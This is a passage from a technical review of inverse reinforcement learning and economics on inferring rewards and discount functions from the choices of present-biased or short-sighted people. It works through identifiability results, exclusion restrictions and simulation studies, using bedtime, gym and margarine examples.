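Researchers must also write down the possible biases in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* describes this line of work as accounting for particular biases, such as short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting. If a person has an unlisted bias, the learner will attribute its effects to the listed biases, to noise, or to the person's preferences.

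More data from the same streets would not remove every ambiguity either. Skalse and Abate showed that many rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, even if the learner knows the person's discount function and type. Observing that behaviour leaves the relative probabilities of these rewards the same as in the prior. The learner can at least report this uncertainty, but its users still need to know which parts of the answer came from behaviour and which came from a uniform prior that the researchers chose for convenience.

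### Watching someone who is still learning

Some ignorance goes away with experience. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film service user who tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. The early choices are poor evidence of what the user likes, but the later ones should be better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can prove about the reward in such cases. They call the observer the *predictor*, which avoids confusion with the person, who is also learning. The person sees the reward of each choice, but the predictor sees only the choices.

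They consider two kinds of person. A *no-regret* person may choose in any way, as long as their average loss from not always making the best choice shrinks to zero. For example, if their total loss is at most the square root of the number of choices, their average loss is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. The other kind makes softmax choices based on their current estimate of the rewards, and this estimate approaches the truth over time.

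| What the predictor must get right | No-regret person | Softmax person |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| How often a softmax chooser would take each action | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of each action | Impossible | Possible |

"Possible" means that the predictor's average error shrinks to zero, and "impossible" means that no method can guarantee this.

The guarantee for the best action has a simple proof. The predictor always guesses that the person's last choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's total loss is then at most 1 more than the person's.

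The impossibility can be proved with a person who orders the same lunch every day. They have no regret if that dish is the only one they like, or if they like every dish equally. The predictor gets the same data in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. More data won't help, because a person who has learned to choose well no longer reveals how they would rank the alternatives.

A softmax chooser keeps making mistakes but makes worse ones less often, so a predictor can infer how bad each mistake is from its frequency. Suppose someone with α = 1 chooses three dishes 60, 30 and 10 times out of 100. The predictor takes the logarithm of each frequency and subtracts the average of the logarithms, which gives rewards of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. It must know α, because with α = 2 the rewards would be half as large. It must also fix the sum of the rewards, here at zero, because adding the same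 amount to each would not change the choices.

Rarely chosen options make the guarantee much weaker, because the error bound is divided by the probability of the least likely choice. For two options whose rewards differ by 1, with α = 1, the part of the bound from random variation in choices is about 0.4 after 10,000 choices, at 95% confidence. If the rewards differ by 5, that part is about 16, more than three times the difference itself.

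Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the guarantee for the best action to tasks with many states, but this seems to need a further assumption. Suppose a coin toss permanently assigns a new employee to one of two offices. Each office has a good coffee machine and a bad one, and the employee always uses the good one. The predictor learns nothing about the other office. The paper scores the predictor's policy over both possible outcomes of the toss, so if the predictor guesses wrong about the other office, its policy loses half the available reward forever, even though the employee has no regret. The guarantee would be safer if it covered only states that the person keeps visiting. The result for softmax choosers in effect does this by giving more weight to states with more visits.

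Both kinds of person eventually learn what is good for them, and neither is present-biased, because the paper sets γ = 1 throughout. The naive gym member fits neither description. Buying a membership and going home has a total reward of −1, while buying one and exercising has a total reward of 13, so the member falls 14 short every time and the average shortfall never shrinks. A predictor that relied on the last choice would rank going home as best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their softmax person is also unrealistic in another way, because this person must eventually estimate the value of every action perfectly. They leave people with limited reasoning ability to later work.

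People can also learn about their own biases. Someone who wastes ten gym memberships and then stops buying them may have changed from naive to sophisticated. The model of Evans and colleagues doesn't allow this change because each agent keeps one type. The same behavior could come from a consistent person who kept meaning to try the gym and finally found out they dislike it. Offering each a membership with a binding commitment to exercise would help tell them apart, because the sophisticated person would probably take it and the other would not.

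## Can patience and present bias be measured from behaviour alone?

Behaviour alone can't reveal how patient someone is. However much a learner sees of one person in one environment, it can pair any discount factor with a reward function that fits the choices perfectly. John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) proved this for exponential discounters. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) extended the result to sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounters, showing that for every pair of β and δ, some reward function fits their choices.

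*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that dynamic discrete choice and maximum causal entropy IRL are the same model when both use the same noise scale, so these results apply to IRL too. To measure patience, an analyst in either field has to add an assumption or collect a different kind of data.

### A reward function for every discount factor

The proof is easiest to follow if the bedtime example has a second choice. Going to bed still leads to a rested morning nine times in ten, and watching the episode never does. In the morning, the person now chooses whether to go for a run or stay in, and then the task ends. Choices are softmax with α = 1.

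The analyst assumes that watching the episode and staying in both have a reward of 0. (Without some assumption like this, the reward would be ambiguous even if the analyst knew the discount factor, as Skalse and Abate showed.) Suppose the person stays in on 5% of rested mornings and 50% of tired ones, and goes to bed on 70.4% of nights. The analyst picks any γ′ and works backwards:

1. Nothing follows the morning choice, so the odds of running give its reward directly. It is ln(95/5), or 2.94, when the person is rested, and 0 when they are tired.
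2. The value of a morning, before the person chooses, is minus the logarithm of the probability of staying in. That gives 3.00 for a rested morning and 0.69 for a tired one, a difference of 2.30.
3. In the evening, the logarithm of the odds of going to bed is 0.87. This must equal the reward for going to bed plus γ′ × 0.9 × 2.30. The analyst sets the reward to whatever makes the two sides equal.

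In a longer task, the analyst repeats the last two steps, working backwards to the beginning of the task. This always works because each point in the task has one unknown reward per action and one equation to fit it. For a sophisticated present-biased person, the weight in step 3 is βδ instead of γ′, and the analyst uses δ to add up the later rewards. Abbring and colleagues show that the result also holds in tasks with no last step.

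The table shows four of the possible explanations. The last column shows what the person would do under each explanation if a rested morning became worth 2 more, perhaps because a friend offered to make breakfast.

| γ′ | Reward for going to bed | Goes to bed now | Goes to bed with breakfast on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | −0.17 | 70% | 85% |
| 0.9 | −1.00 | 70% | 92% |
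| 1 | −1.21 | 70% | 93% |

The person may enjoy going to bed and ignore tomorrow, or dislike going to bed and do it for the benefit tomorrow. Choosing γ′ by cross-validation would not help tell these apart, because every row predicts held-back nights equally well.

Some predictions are the same whichever row is correct. If going to bed brought an extra immediate reward of 0.5, every row would predict that the person goes to bed on 80% of nights. Predictions about changes to what happens later, such as the breakfast, generally differ between rows. Rawat and Rust cite work on which predictions are the same in every case.

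### Roadworks and rival prices

One solution is to find a variable that changes a person's future prospects but not their immediate reward. The assumption that a variable has this property is an *exclusion restriction*. Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 how such restrictions can reveal an exponential discount factor.

Suppose that on some mornings, roadworks start early outside the person's window. Going to bed then leads to a rested morning only half the time. The person knows the schedule, and goes to bed on 50.9% of the nights before roadworks. If the analyst allows the reward for going to bed to differ between the two kinds of night, every γ′ still fits:

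| γ′ | Reward for bed on quiet nights | Reward for bed before roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| 0.9 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −1.21 | −1.12 |

But tomorrow's roadworks shouldn't change how pleasant it is to go to bed tonight. If the two rewards must be equal, only γ′ = 0.9 fits.

The answer is only as good as the assumptions behind it, and small errors in them can have large effects:

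- If the thought of the roadworks makes going to bed just 0.09 less pleasant, the person will appear to have a discount factor of almost 1.
- If staying in is 0.5 more pleasant after a good night's sleep, a person with γ = 0.74 will look like one with γ = 0.9. Abbring and colleagues note that this kind of data can't disprove the assumption that the reference action is always worth 0.
- If the person thinks that roadworks lower the chance of a good night only to 70%, a γ of 0.9 will look like 0.45. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.
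- If choices are noisier in the evening, with α = 0.7, a γ of 0.9 will look like 0.63.

The third error is a serious one for IRL, since it means that an ignorant person can look like an impatient one.

Abbring and colleagues apply their method to margarine purchases. Shoppers choose between four brands and some other spread, and buying a brand makes them loyal to it, which changes how much they will enjoy each brand next time. The price of brand A doesn't affect how much a shopper enjoys brand B today. But today's prices help predict next week's, so the price of A affects how much a shopper stands to lose later by switching loyalty to B. A far-sighted shopper should take this into account when deciding whether to buy B, and a short-sighted one should not.

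The test works only when the purchase would change the shopper's loyalty. Someone loyal to B will stay loyal whether they buy B or another spread, so their response to the price of A can't be used to measure patience. The model has 120 states (30 price groups times four possible loyalties), and 3,400 pairs of them can serve as exclusion restrictions.

Several discount factors can also satisfy the same exclusion restriction. Suppose a variable makes one option better by 1 at the next step and worse by 1 at the step after that. The effect on the option's value is γ − γ², which is 0.16 for both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8. Abbring and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the number of exponential discount factors that satisfy one restriction in a task with no last step is at most the number of states. Further restrictions can rule out some of these.

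An earlier study of the same margarine data, by Daljord and co-authors, assumed exponential discounting and estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. If this measured the shoppers' general patience, they would give a reward four weeks away less than 3% of the weight of an immediate one. It seems more likely that the estimate is low because shoppers give little thought to their future loyalty to a margarine brand.

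### More people or more environments

The nights with and without roadworks are in effect two environments with the same reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if two softmax demonstrators share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in how actions affect their environments, their choices usually determine the reward up to a constant. The analyst must know both discount factors, but not the reward of any reference action.

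The proof uses the fact that a person's choices determine the reward once the analyst knows the value of every state to that person. Since the two people share a reward, the analyst can equate the two expressions for it. This gives one equation for each action in each state, with two unknown values per state. There are usually enough equations if the actions lead to sufficiently varied outcomes.

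For example, suppose the analyst doesn't know the reward for going to bed or how much better a rested morning is than a tired one. One person with γ = 0.9 goes to bed on 70.4% of quiet nights, and another with γ = 0.5 does so on 50.9%. The difference in their log-odds is 0.83, which must equal (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.9 times the advantage of a rested morning. The advantage is therefore 2.30, and the reward for going to bed is −1.

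If the analyst wrongly believes that the second person's discount factor is 0.7, the same calculation gives an advantage of 4.6 and a reward of −2.9. These numbers fit both people's behaviour perfectly, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from the data. The method also needs the two people to have quite different discount factors. If the second person's γ were 0.88, that person would go to bed only about one percentage point less often than the first, and a small sampling error could double the estimated reward or reverse its sign.

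Yao and colleagues offer limited evidence that the analyst can also infer the discount factors when experts have different horizons. They adapt a test from *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that checks whether any reward fits a given set of discount factors. They then apply it to three small simulated tasks, trying every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. Rawat and Rust overstate this evidence when they cite it as showing that such experts identify both rewards and discount factors.

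With three experts, only the true combination of discount factors fitted in each task. With two experts in the simplest task, every pair fitted, each with its own reward. About 40% of those rewards led to poor behaviour in new tasks. Yao and colleagues explain that each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns, but they do not prove that three experts are enough in general.

In the bedtime example, no number of experts would be enough, because each new expert adds one log-odds and one unknown discount factor, so the unknowns always outnumber the log-odds. More experts help only when each makes many different choices that depend on the same discount factor.

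The test also uses the experts' exact choice probabilities. When Yao and colleagues used experts who always choose the best action, their algorithm ranked the discount factors correctly but did not recover their values. In the simplest task, it estimated them as about 0, 0.35 and 1.

All of this assumes that the experts want the same thing. Yao and colleagues suggest intensive care as a case where experts' horizons might differ, because some doctors take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. But if one doctor is more worried about complications than another, the learner will mistake a difference in values for a difference in patience.

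A single person can sometimes provide the comparison, if the task has a deadline. Choices on the last day depend only on immediate rewards, while earlier choices also depend on future ones. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices can determine the reward up to a constant if γ is known, the reward doesn't change over time, and the person can reach the same states at different distances from the deadline. Abbring and colleagues allow exclusion restrictions between time periods, so the discount factor could in principle be inferred from choices before a deadline too. This would not work for someone who finds the task more tiring as the days go by, because their immediate reward would change at the same time as the future rewards still available to them.

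### Adding a prior, or starting from a known reward

A Bayesian learner can always produce an estimate of γ, even when the data carry no information about it. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a learner that infers a probability distribution over rewards and noise levels. They note that it could infer γ in the same way, given a prior. They mention promising preliminary results but don't report them, and γ is known in the experiments they do report.

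Suppose the learner in the bedtime example has a uniform prior on γ between 0 and 1, and a normal prior on the reward for going to bed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After thousands of quiet nights, its most likely value for γ will be 0.42, where the reward for going to bed is 0, the centre of its prior. The true value, 0.9, ends up about 61% as likely as 0.42, and more quiet nights will not change this. Only different data, such as nights before roadworks, could correct the estimate.

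A prior based on evidence can still be useful. If other studies show that people rarely find going to bed pleasant in itself, the learner can reasonably give less weight to explanations that assume they do. But users may mistake 0.42 for a measurement.

Another approach is to assume the reward is known and estimate the discount function instead. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl do this for tasks in continuous time. At the moment a person switches from one action to another, both actions must have the same value, so the algorithm searches for the discount function that makes the values as close as possible at those moments.

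For example, suppose someone can repeatedly take 1 immediately or wait one step for 1.1, and begins to wait after five steps. If they judge rewards by their distance from the start, with hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kd) at delay d, the weight at delay 5 must be 1.1 times the weight at delay 6, which gives k = 0.2. This estimate depends heavily on knowing the reward. If the later reward were really worth 1.15, the same behaviour would give k = 0.6.

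Schultheis and colleagues also assume that the person acts optimally and that the workings of the environment and the form of the discount function are known, which leaves two parameters to estimate. They tested the method on two simulated problems, but not on people. In one problem the choice was between saving and spending income, and in the other it was between moving towards a small nearby reward and a large distant one. In both, the best-fitting parameters were close to the true ones.

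Their agent also lacks the kind of present bias that leads someone to plan to exercise and then go home. It keeps weighting rewards as seen from the start of the task, as a resolute agent does, so it becomes more patient as time passes. The person who goes home becomes less patient as the effort gets closer, so applying the method to them would require a different model of how they plan.

### Why the product is easier to measure than its parts

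Measuring present bias is harder than measuring patience because the analyst has to separate β from δ. The roadworks don't allow this, since they change only the value of the next step, which a quasi-hyperbolic person weights by βδ. The result of 0.9 would then be the product βδ, which could mean β = 0.9 and δ = 1, or β = 1 and δ = 0.9.

To separate the two, the analyst needs choices with consequences at least two steps away. The table shows three people with the same product.

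| β | δ | Weight at delay 1 | Weight at delay 2 | Weight at delay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

In a task with three periods, the first two people differ only in the weight they give the final period, which is 0.20 for one and 0.16 for the other. This difference is hard to detect because whatever improves the final period often improves the middle one too. Abbring and colleagues find that β and δ are interchangeable in all but one term of the equation for the earliest choice. They expect that term to be highly correlated with the others in real samples.

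In a simulated task with three periods and six states, a million people all had β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. The method recovered both numbers when given the exact choice probabilities. Across 100 simulated datasets with ordinary sampling variation, the estimates of β and δ were spread out along the curve βδ = 0.4 but stayed fairly close to it. An exponential model fitted to data from the same population gave a discount factor of 0.40.

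A δ of 0.5 is very low, which probably made the task harder by giving the final period little weight. Data on longer delays should help. A person with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.99 gives a reward at delay 1 the same weight as an exponential discounter with γ = 0.891 does, but at delay 10 the weights are 0.81 and 0.32. However, according to the paper's introduction, the same problem appears in the margarine data, where the task has no last step. Readers can't check this, because the version released in 2025 omits those results. Daljord, who computed them, died in 2020, and the surviving researchers no longer have access to the data.

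The present-biased person with δ = 0.99 cares, by their long-run standards, about roughly the next 100 steps, while the exponential discounter with γ = 0.891 cares about only the next nine or so. An assistant that knew only the product βδ could not tell whether to help the person resist temptation or accept that they care little about the future.

The equations may also have more than one solution. Abbring and colleagues prove that, with two exclusion restrictions and no last step, the number of possible pairs of β and δ is usually no more than the square of the number of states. For the margarine model, that limit is 14,400. The true number may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one pair.

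The method works only for sophisticated people. To calculate the value of the future, the analyst needs to know what people expect to do later, and only a sophisticated person's expectations match their observed behaviour. In the gym example, Evans and colleagues' naive agent exercises on 27% of visits but expects to exercise on 88%, and the analyst sees only the 27%.

### Mammograms and mosquito nets

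Economists have nevertheless tried to estimate present bias from everyday decisions, including for people who are partially naive. In 2015, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang published a study of mammography decisions. A mammogram is unpleasant or inconvenient now and may bring a large benefit later, so a present-biased woman might keep putting it off. They modelled women's choices to estimate β, δ, and the β that a woman expects her later selves to have.

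Fang and Wang relied on exclusion restrictions. In a study like this, a suitable variable might be one that changes a woman's risk of cancer without changing what the scan is like. Even a family history of the disease might not qualify, because it could make the scan more frightening as well as more useful.

Abbring and Daljord later concluded that Fang and Wang's main claim has no implications for whether the model's parameters can be identified, and that their main proof is incorrect and incomplete. Fang and Wang also cite a theorem to show that their model always has a solution, but according to Abbring and colleagues, the theorem doesn't cover that model.

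The estimates could still be right even though the proof failed. Abbring and colleagues think the mammography model may still be identified, and they are more confident about a 2017 study of welfare benefits by Marc Chan that builds on the same idea. But without a valid proof, other values of the three numbers might explain the mammography decisions equally well. A useful check would be to report how well a wide range of values fits the data.

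Aprajit Mahajan, Christian Michel and Alessandro Tarozzi prove a stronger theoretical result in their 2019 study of demand for insecticide-treated mosquito nets. In a model with three periods, a particular set of exclusion restrictions gives a single answer for partially naive people. As in any such study, the answer depends on whether the restrictions are true. Even a unique answer may be estimated imprecisely, as in the simulated task with a million people, where the estimates of β and δ were widely scattered.

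### Asking twice, or offering a commitment

Abbring and colleagues conclude that exclusion restrictions are a poor way to detect present bias because they don't capture its defining feature, preference reversal. They suggest looking for reversals directly, using an approach closer to that of laboratory experiments.

Suppose someone with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 considers 100 units of reward now as good as 250 at the next step. The ratio, 0.4, is βδ. For two consecutive later steps, they consider 100 at the earlier step as good as 200 at the later one. This ratio, 0.5, is δ alone, because the comparison between later steps doesn't depend on β. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives β = 0.8.

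This calculation assumes that the person would enjoy a given reward equally at every step. Abbring and colleagues point out that someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year, might be hungry today rather than present-biased. Repeating the questions on many days would help rule this out.

Demand for commitment could also provide evidence of present bias, since only a sophisticated present-biased person would pay for a contract that merely removes options. Abbring and colleagues considered this more promising than exclusion restrictions, but knew of no dynamic discrete choice study that had formally used it to identify present bias.

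An analyst who knows the rewards can even work out β from the highest price someone will pay. In the gym example with δ = 1, a membership with a binding commitment to exercise is worth −1 + β × (−16 + 30) at the start. A sophisticated person with β = 0.5 would pay up to 6 for it, and one with β = 0.4 would pay up to 4.6.

A refusal is much harder to interpret, because it could come from a naive person or from a sophisticated one with β above 0.53, who will exercise without the commitment.

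Commitment also means giving up flexibility. Suppose exercise brings a disutility of 1.6 now and a benefit of 2 later, and a sophisticated person, who knows they are present-biased, has β = 0.9, δ = 1 and α = 1. If α reflects circumstances that the analyst can't see, such as a headache or bad weather, the person benefits from being able to respond to them. By long-run standards, choosing freely is then worth about 0.91 and being forced to exercise is worth 0.4, so the person should refuse the contract despite their present bias.

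Asking people to choose in advance and again at the last moment avoids much of this difficulty. A naive person who plans to exercise and then goes home reveals a reversal even if they didn't foresee it. But someone has to ask for both choices, because recordings of everyday behaviour usually contain only the final one.

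## Does modelling the bias work better than ignoring it?

In simulations, a learner given a correct model of its demonstrator's short-sightedness infers the reward far better than one that treats short-sightedness as random error. The advantage is less certain when the learner has to estimate the bias from data, and no published test seems to have measured it for present bias in real people.

### What a short-sighted driver reveals

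Planning programs usually compute values with the *Bellman equation*, which sets the value of a state to the immediate reward of the best action plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A program starts with rough values and applies the equation repeatedly until they settle. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate biased demonstrators by altering this equation. Three of their alterations concern time:

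- They lower γ.
- They apply the equation only h times, so rewards within h steps count fully and later ones don't count at all.
- They replace the sum with (r + V) ÷ (1 + kV), where r is the immediate reward and V is the value of the next state. They call this hyperbolic discounting.

The hyperbolic version does not produce the preference reversals that usually come with hyperbolic discounting. If the only reward is R, and it is t steps away, its value is R/(1 + ktR), and the reciprocal of that value is 1/R + kt. Postponing two rewards by 30 days adds 30k to both reciprocals, so the order of the rewards never changes. A demonstrator who takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow would also take 100 in 30 days over 110 in 31. This demonstrator also discounts large rewards more steeply than small ones, whereas Thaler's respondents did the opposite. Only the demonstrator that looks h steps ahead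 is time-inconsistent, for the same reason as someone who always cares only about the next thirty days.

The learner starts with equal probabilities for a set of candidate rewards and updates them with Bayes' rule as it watches. Chan and colleagues score it by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the final probability it gives the true reward. A learner that is certain of the true reward scores 0. With four candidates, a learner that has learned nothing scores ln 4, or 1.386.

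In their driving test, a car must merge into a lane with two slower cars. The four candidate rewards differ in how much they reward speed. The driver plans three, five or seven steps ahead, and the learner is given this number.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The learner learns almost nothing from the driver who plans furthest ahead, because that driver merges between the two cars however much speed matters. The other two also merge unless they care a lot about speed, in which case they overtake by going off the road. The learner can therefore infer from this bad driving that they care a lot about speed.

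The same thing happens in a small gridworld with a reward of 4 and a smaller reward worth either 1 or 0. An optimal demonstrator always heads for the 4, so we can't infer the smaller reward's value from its route. A demonstrator that looks five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1.

On the merging task, Chan and colleagues also tried a second IRL method, which returns a single best guess of the reward instead of probabilities. The similarity between the inferred and true rewards was 0.999 for the three-step driver and 0.350 for the seven-step driver, where 1 is a perfect match. They started the search from the true reward, which probably inflates all these figures. A car that optimised the poor guess still drove fairly well in the same scene, scoring 0.856 on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is driving straight ahead at constant speed. As with the shortened horizons of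 Xu and colleagues, good behaviour in a familiar environment is weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

Chan and colleagues ran a larger test on 20 random tasks with ten states and 64 candidate rewards. Given 30 steps of behaviour, the best setting of each time-related bias improved on a perfectly optimal demonstrator, but ordinary softmax noise with α = 10 helped more than any of them, so we should not conclude that short-sightedness is specially informative. Both the biases and the noise probably help because a demonstrator who always takes the best action shows only which action is best, not by how much. Chan and colleagues nevertheless suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots, but say this needs testing on real users.

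### The cost of calling it noise

The extra information helps only if the learner's model of the demonstrator is roughly right. When Chan and colleagues gave the learner a softmax model instead, the loss was much larger than the differences between biases, in both the random tasks and the driving task. In some cases the learner would have done better by ignoring the demonstrations and keeping its original probabilities. They show these losses only in graphs.

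The gym example shows how observing someone can leave a learner with the wrong discount function worse off than not observing them. Suppose the learner is given that exercise is worth −16 and must infer whether its later benefit is 30, the true value, or 0. It starts with even odds, for a log loss of 0.69, and observes a person with k = 1 and α = 1 choose once, at the gym door, whether to exercise. If the learner has the person's discount function, its log loss falls slightly, to an average of 0.63. If it instead assumes exponential discounting with γ′ = 0.9, its average log loss rises to about 8. The exponential learner predicts that anyone who would gain 30 will almost always exercise, so when the person goes home, as they do 73% of the time, it gives the true value a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

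Approximate models of the bias recovered much of the loss. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. A learner also did better if it mistook a low γ for planning a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse. Both errors concern how short-sighted a person is, and neither involves mistaking a naive person for a sophisticated one.

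Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether better models always bring better rewards. In the worst case they don't. Hong and colleagues construct demonstrators who differ from the learner's model by as little as one likes, yet lead it to a badly wrong reward. The construction places the differences on exactly the actions that the learner happens to see, which is unlikely to occur naturally. Under stronger assumptions, they prove a reassuring limit:

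average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

Here c describes how sharply choice probabilities curve as the reward changes, and the divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When the only mistake is the discount factor, the divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × R_max × |γ′ − γ| ÷ [(1 − γ′)(1 − γ)]

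For five actions, R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, the formula gives a bound of 900. The divergence between two such policies can't exceed about 202, so the bound isn't useful here. The bound of Xu and colleagues has a similar problem at long horizons.

The guarantee also doesn't cover some of the most important demonstrators, because it requires the logarithm of each choice probability to be a concave function of the reward. This rules out the sudden jumps that sophisticated agents' choices can make near a tie. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a single reward, so the guarantee doesn't address the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found.

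Their simulations are more encouraging than the formula. In three gridworlds, they lowered the demonstrator's γ, which made it more impatient but still time-consistent, while the learner kept the original value. Small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the reward.

Zatezalo's bachelor's thesis, *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* (2023), applied standard maximum entropy IRL to naive and sophisticated demonstrators on a grid of 36 squares and compared routes with those of an optimal agent. The best similarity scores were 39% for naive demonstrators, 43% for sophisticated ones and 45% for impatient but consistent ones. Because the consistent demonstrators scored only slightly higher, these scores are weak evidence about the effect of time inconsistency itself. Zatezalo also acknowledges that the two inconsistent agents may not accurately reproduce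 the originals.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

If assuming the wrong bias is risky, a learner could instead try to use examples to find out how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) does this with a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. The network takes in a map and a reward for each square, and outputs a probability for each move. Because the network is differentiable, the learner can calculate how a small change to any part of it, or to the rewards, would alter its predictions. The learner can therefore hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it plans like the demonstrator, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until it predicts the demonstrator's behaviour.

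Adjusting both at once is hopeless without further assumptions, since a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Shah and colleagues assume throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They then try two ways of pinning down the planner:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network first learns to plan from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then infers the rewards behind 1,000 others.
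- **The demonstrator is nearly optimal.** The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts its planning and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

They tested both on randomly generated grids of 196 squares, with rewards on seven squares in each grid. The score is the true reward an optimal planner earns when it plans using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table includes networks trained to assume an optimal or a softmax demonstrator, and an exact planner that uses the real Bellman calculation and assumes a consistent, near-optimal demonstrator.

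| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes softmax | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, none known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Softmax, no bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
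| Naive with softmax | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated with softmax | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. For the noise-free naive demonstrator, learning with some known rewards raised the score from 86.4 to 91.1, but an exact planner that ignored the bias scored 96.1. The network makes only ten passes of an approximate calculation, so its estimates of a plan's value are sometimes wrong, and the learner then adjusts the rewards to compensate for those errors.

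Ignoring the bias did little harm here, partly because of the task. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows where that square is, and that knowing this lets an assistant do nearly everything right. The test would be harder if the demonstrator, like the naive gym member, never reached the goal.

The result reverses when the demonstrators have softmax noise. With some rewards known, the learned planner scored 98.5 for the naive demonstrator, while the exact planner scored 47.7. Most of that gap comes from noise rather than time inconsistency, because the exact planner scored only 8.7 for a noisy demonstrator with no bias. A fairer comparison is with the network that accounted for noise, which scored 77.3 for the naive demonstrator. The learned planner beat it by 21 points there but by less than one point for the unbiased demonstrator, so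 something about hyperbolic discounting did make learning worthwhile. That may not have been the bias itself, since discounting also makes softmax choices between distant rewards more random, and the learned planner may have gained mainly by learning how random they were.

When no rewards were known, the gain disappeared for the noisy naive demonstrator and nearly disappeared for the sophisticated one. The experiment also didn't include an exact planner with the correct discounting and noise, which would have shown most directly how much a correct model of the bias helps.

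### When good predictions come with a useless reward

Shah and colleagues also removed the initial training on optimal agents, to see whether it mattered. The network then predicted the naive demonstrator's moves better than any other version when the walls were rearranged, at 71% against 62% or less. But the reward it inferred earned 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner, whose reward earned 96.1%, predicted only 25% of the moves. (Several moves are often equally good in these grids, which lowers all the prediction scores.)

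Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, meaning whatever turns the reward into behaviour. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner connects the two. At least four descriptions fit someone who buys gym memberships and goes home:

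- They want to be fit but are present-biased.
- They enjoy each thing they do, and always do what is most enjoyable at that moment.
- They want nothing, and act out of habit.
- They want to be unfit, but plan in a way that works against whatever they want.

The ambiguity Skalse and Abate describe remains even if the learner knows the planner. Not knowing the planner adds a further ambiguity, and watching the person in more environments won't necessarily remove it.

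Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that this measure favours the wrong answers. Describing a person as acting out of habit takes hardly more code than describing the behaviour itself, while a believable account of human bias takes a good deal more. An account in which the person works against their own wishes needs little more than two minus signs added to the believable one. Parts of the argument are informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that made the believable account the shortest.

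The theorem shows only that some assumption about the bias or the reward has to come from outside the behaviour, not that the task is hopeless. Shah and colleagues supplied one by revealing some rewards or by starting from a nearly optimal planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, and take this as a sign that people share such assumptions.

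### A donut and a kale smoothie

One such assumption is that a person has two decision systems and that only one of them represents what the person wants. Alexander Peysakhovich's *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* gives a donut a reward of 1 for the fast, short-sighted system 1 and −1 for the deliberate system 2. A kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. System 2 makes the choice, but loses ψ units of value for each unit it denies system 1.

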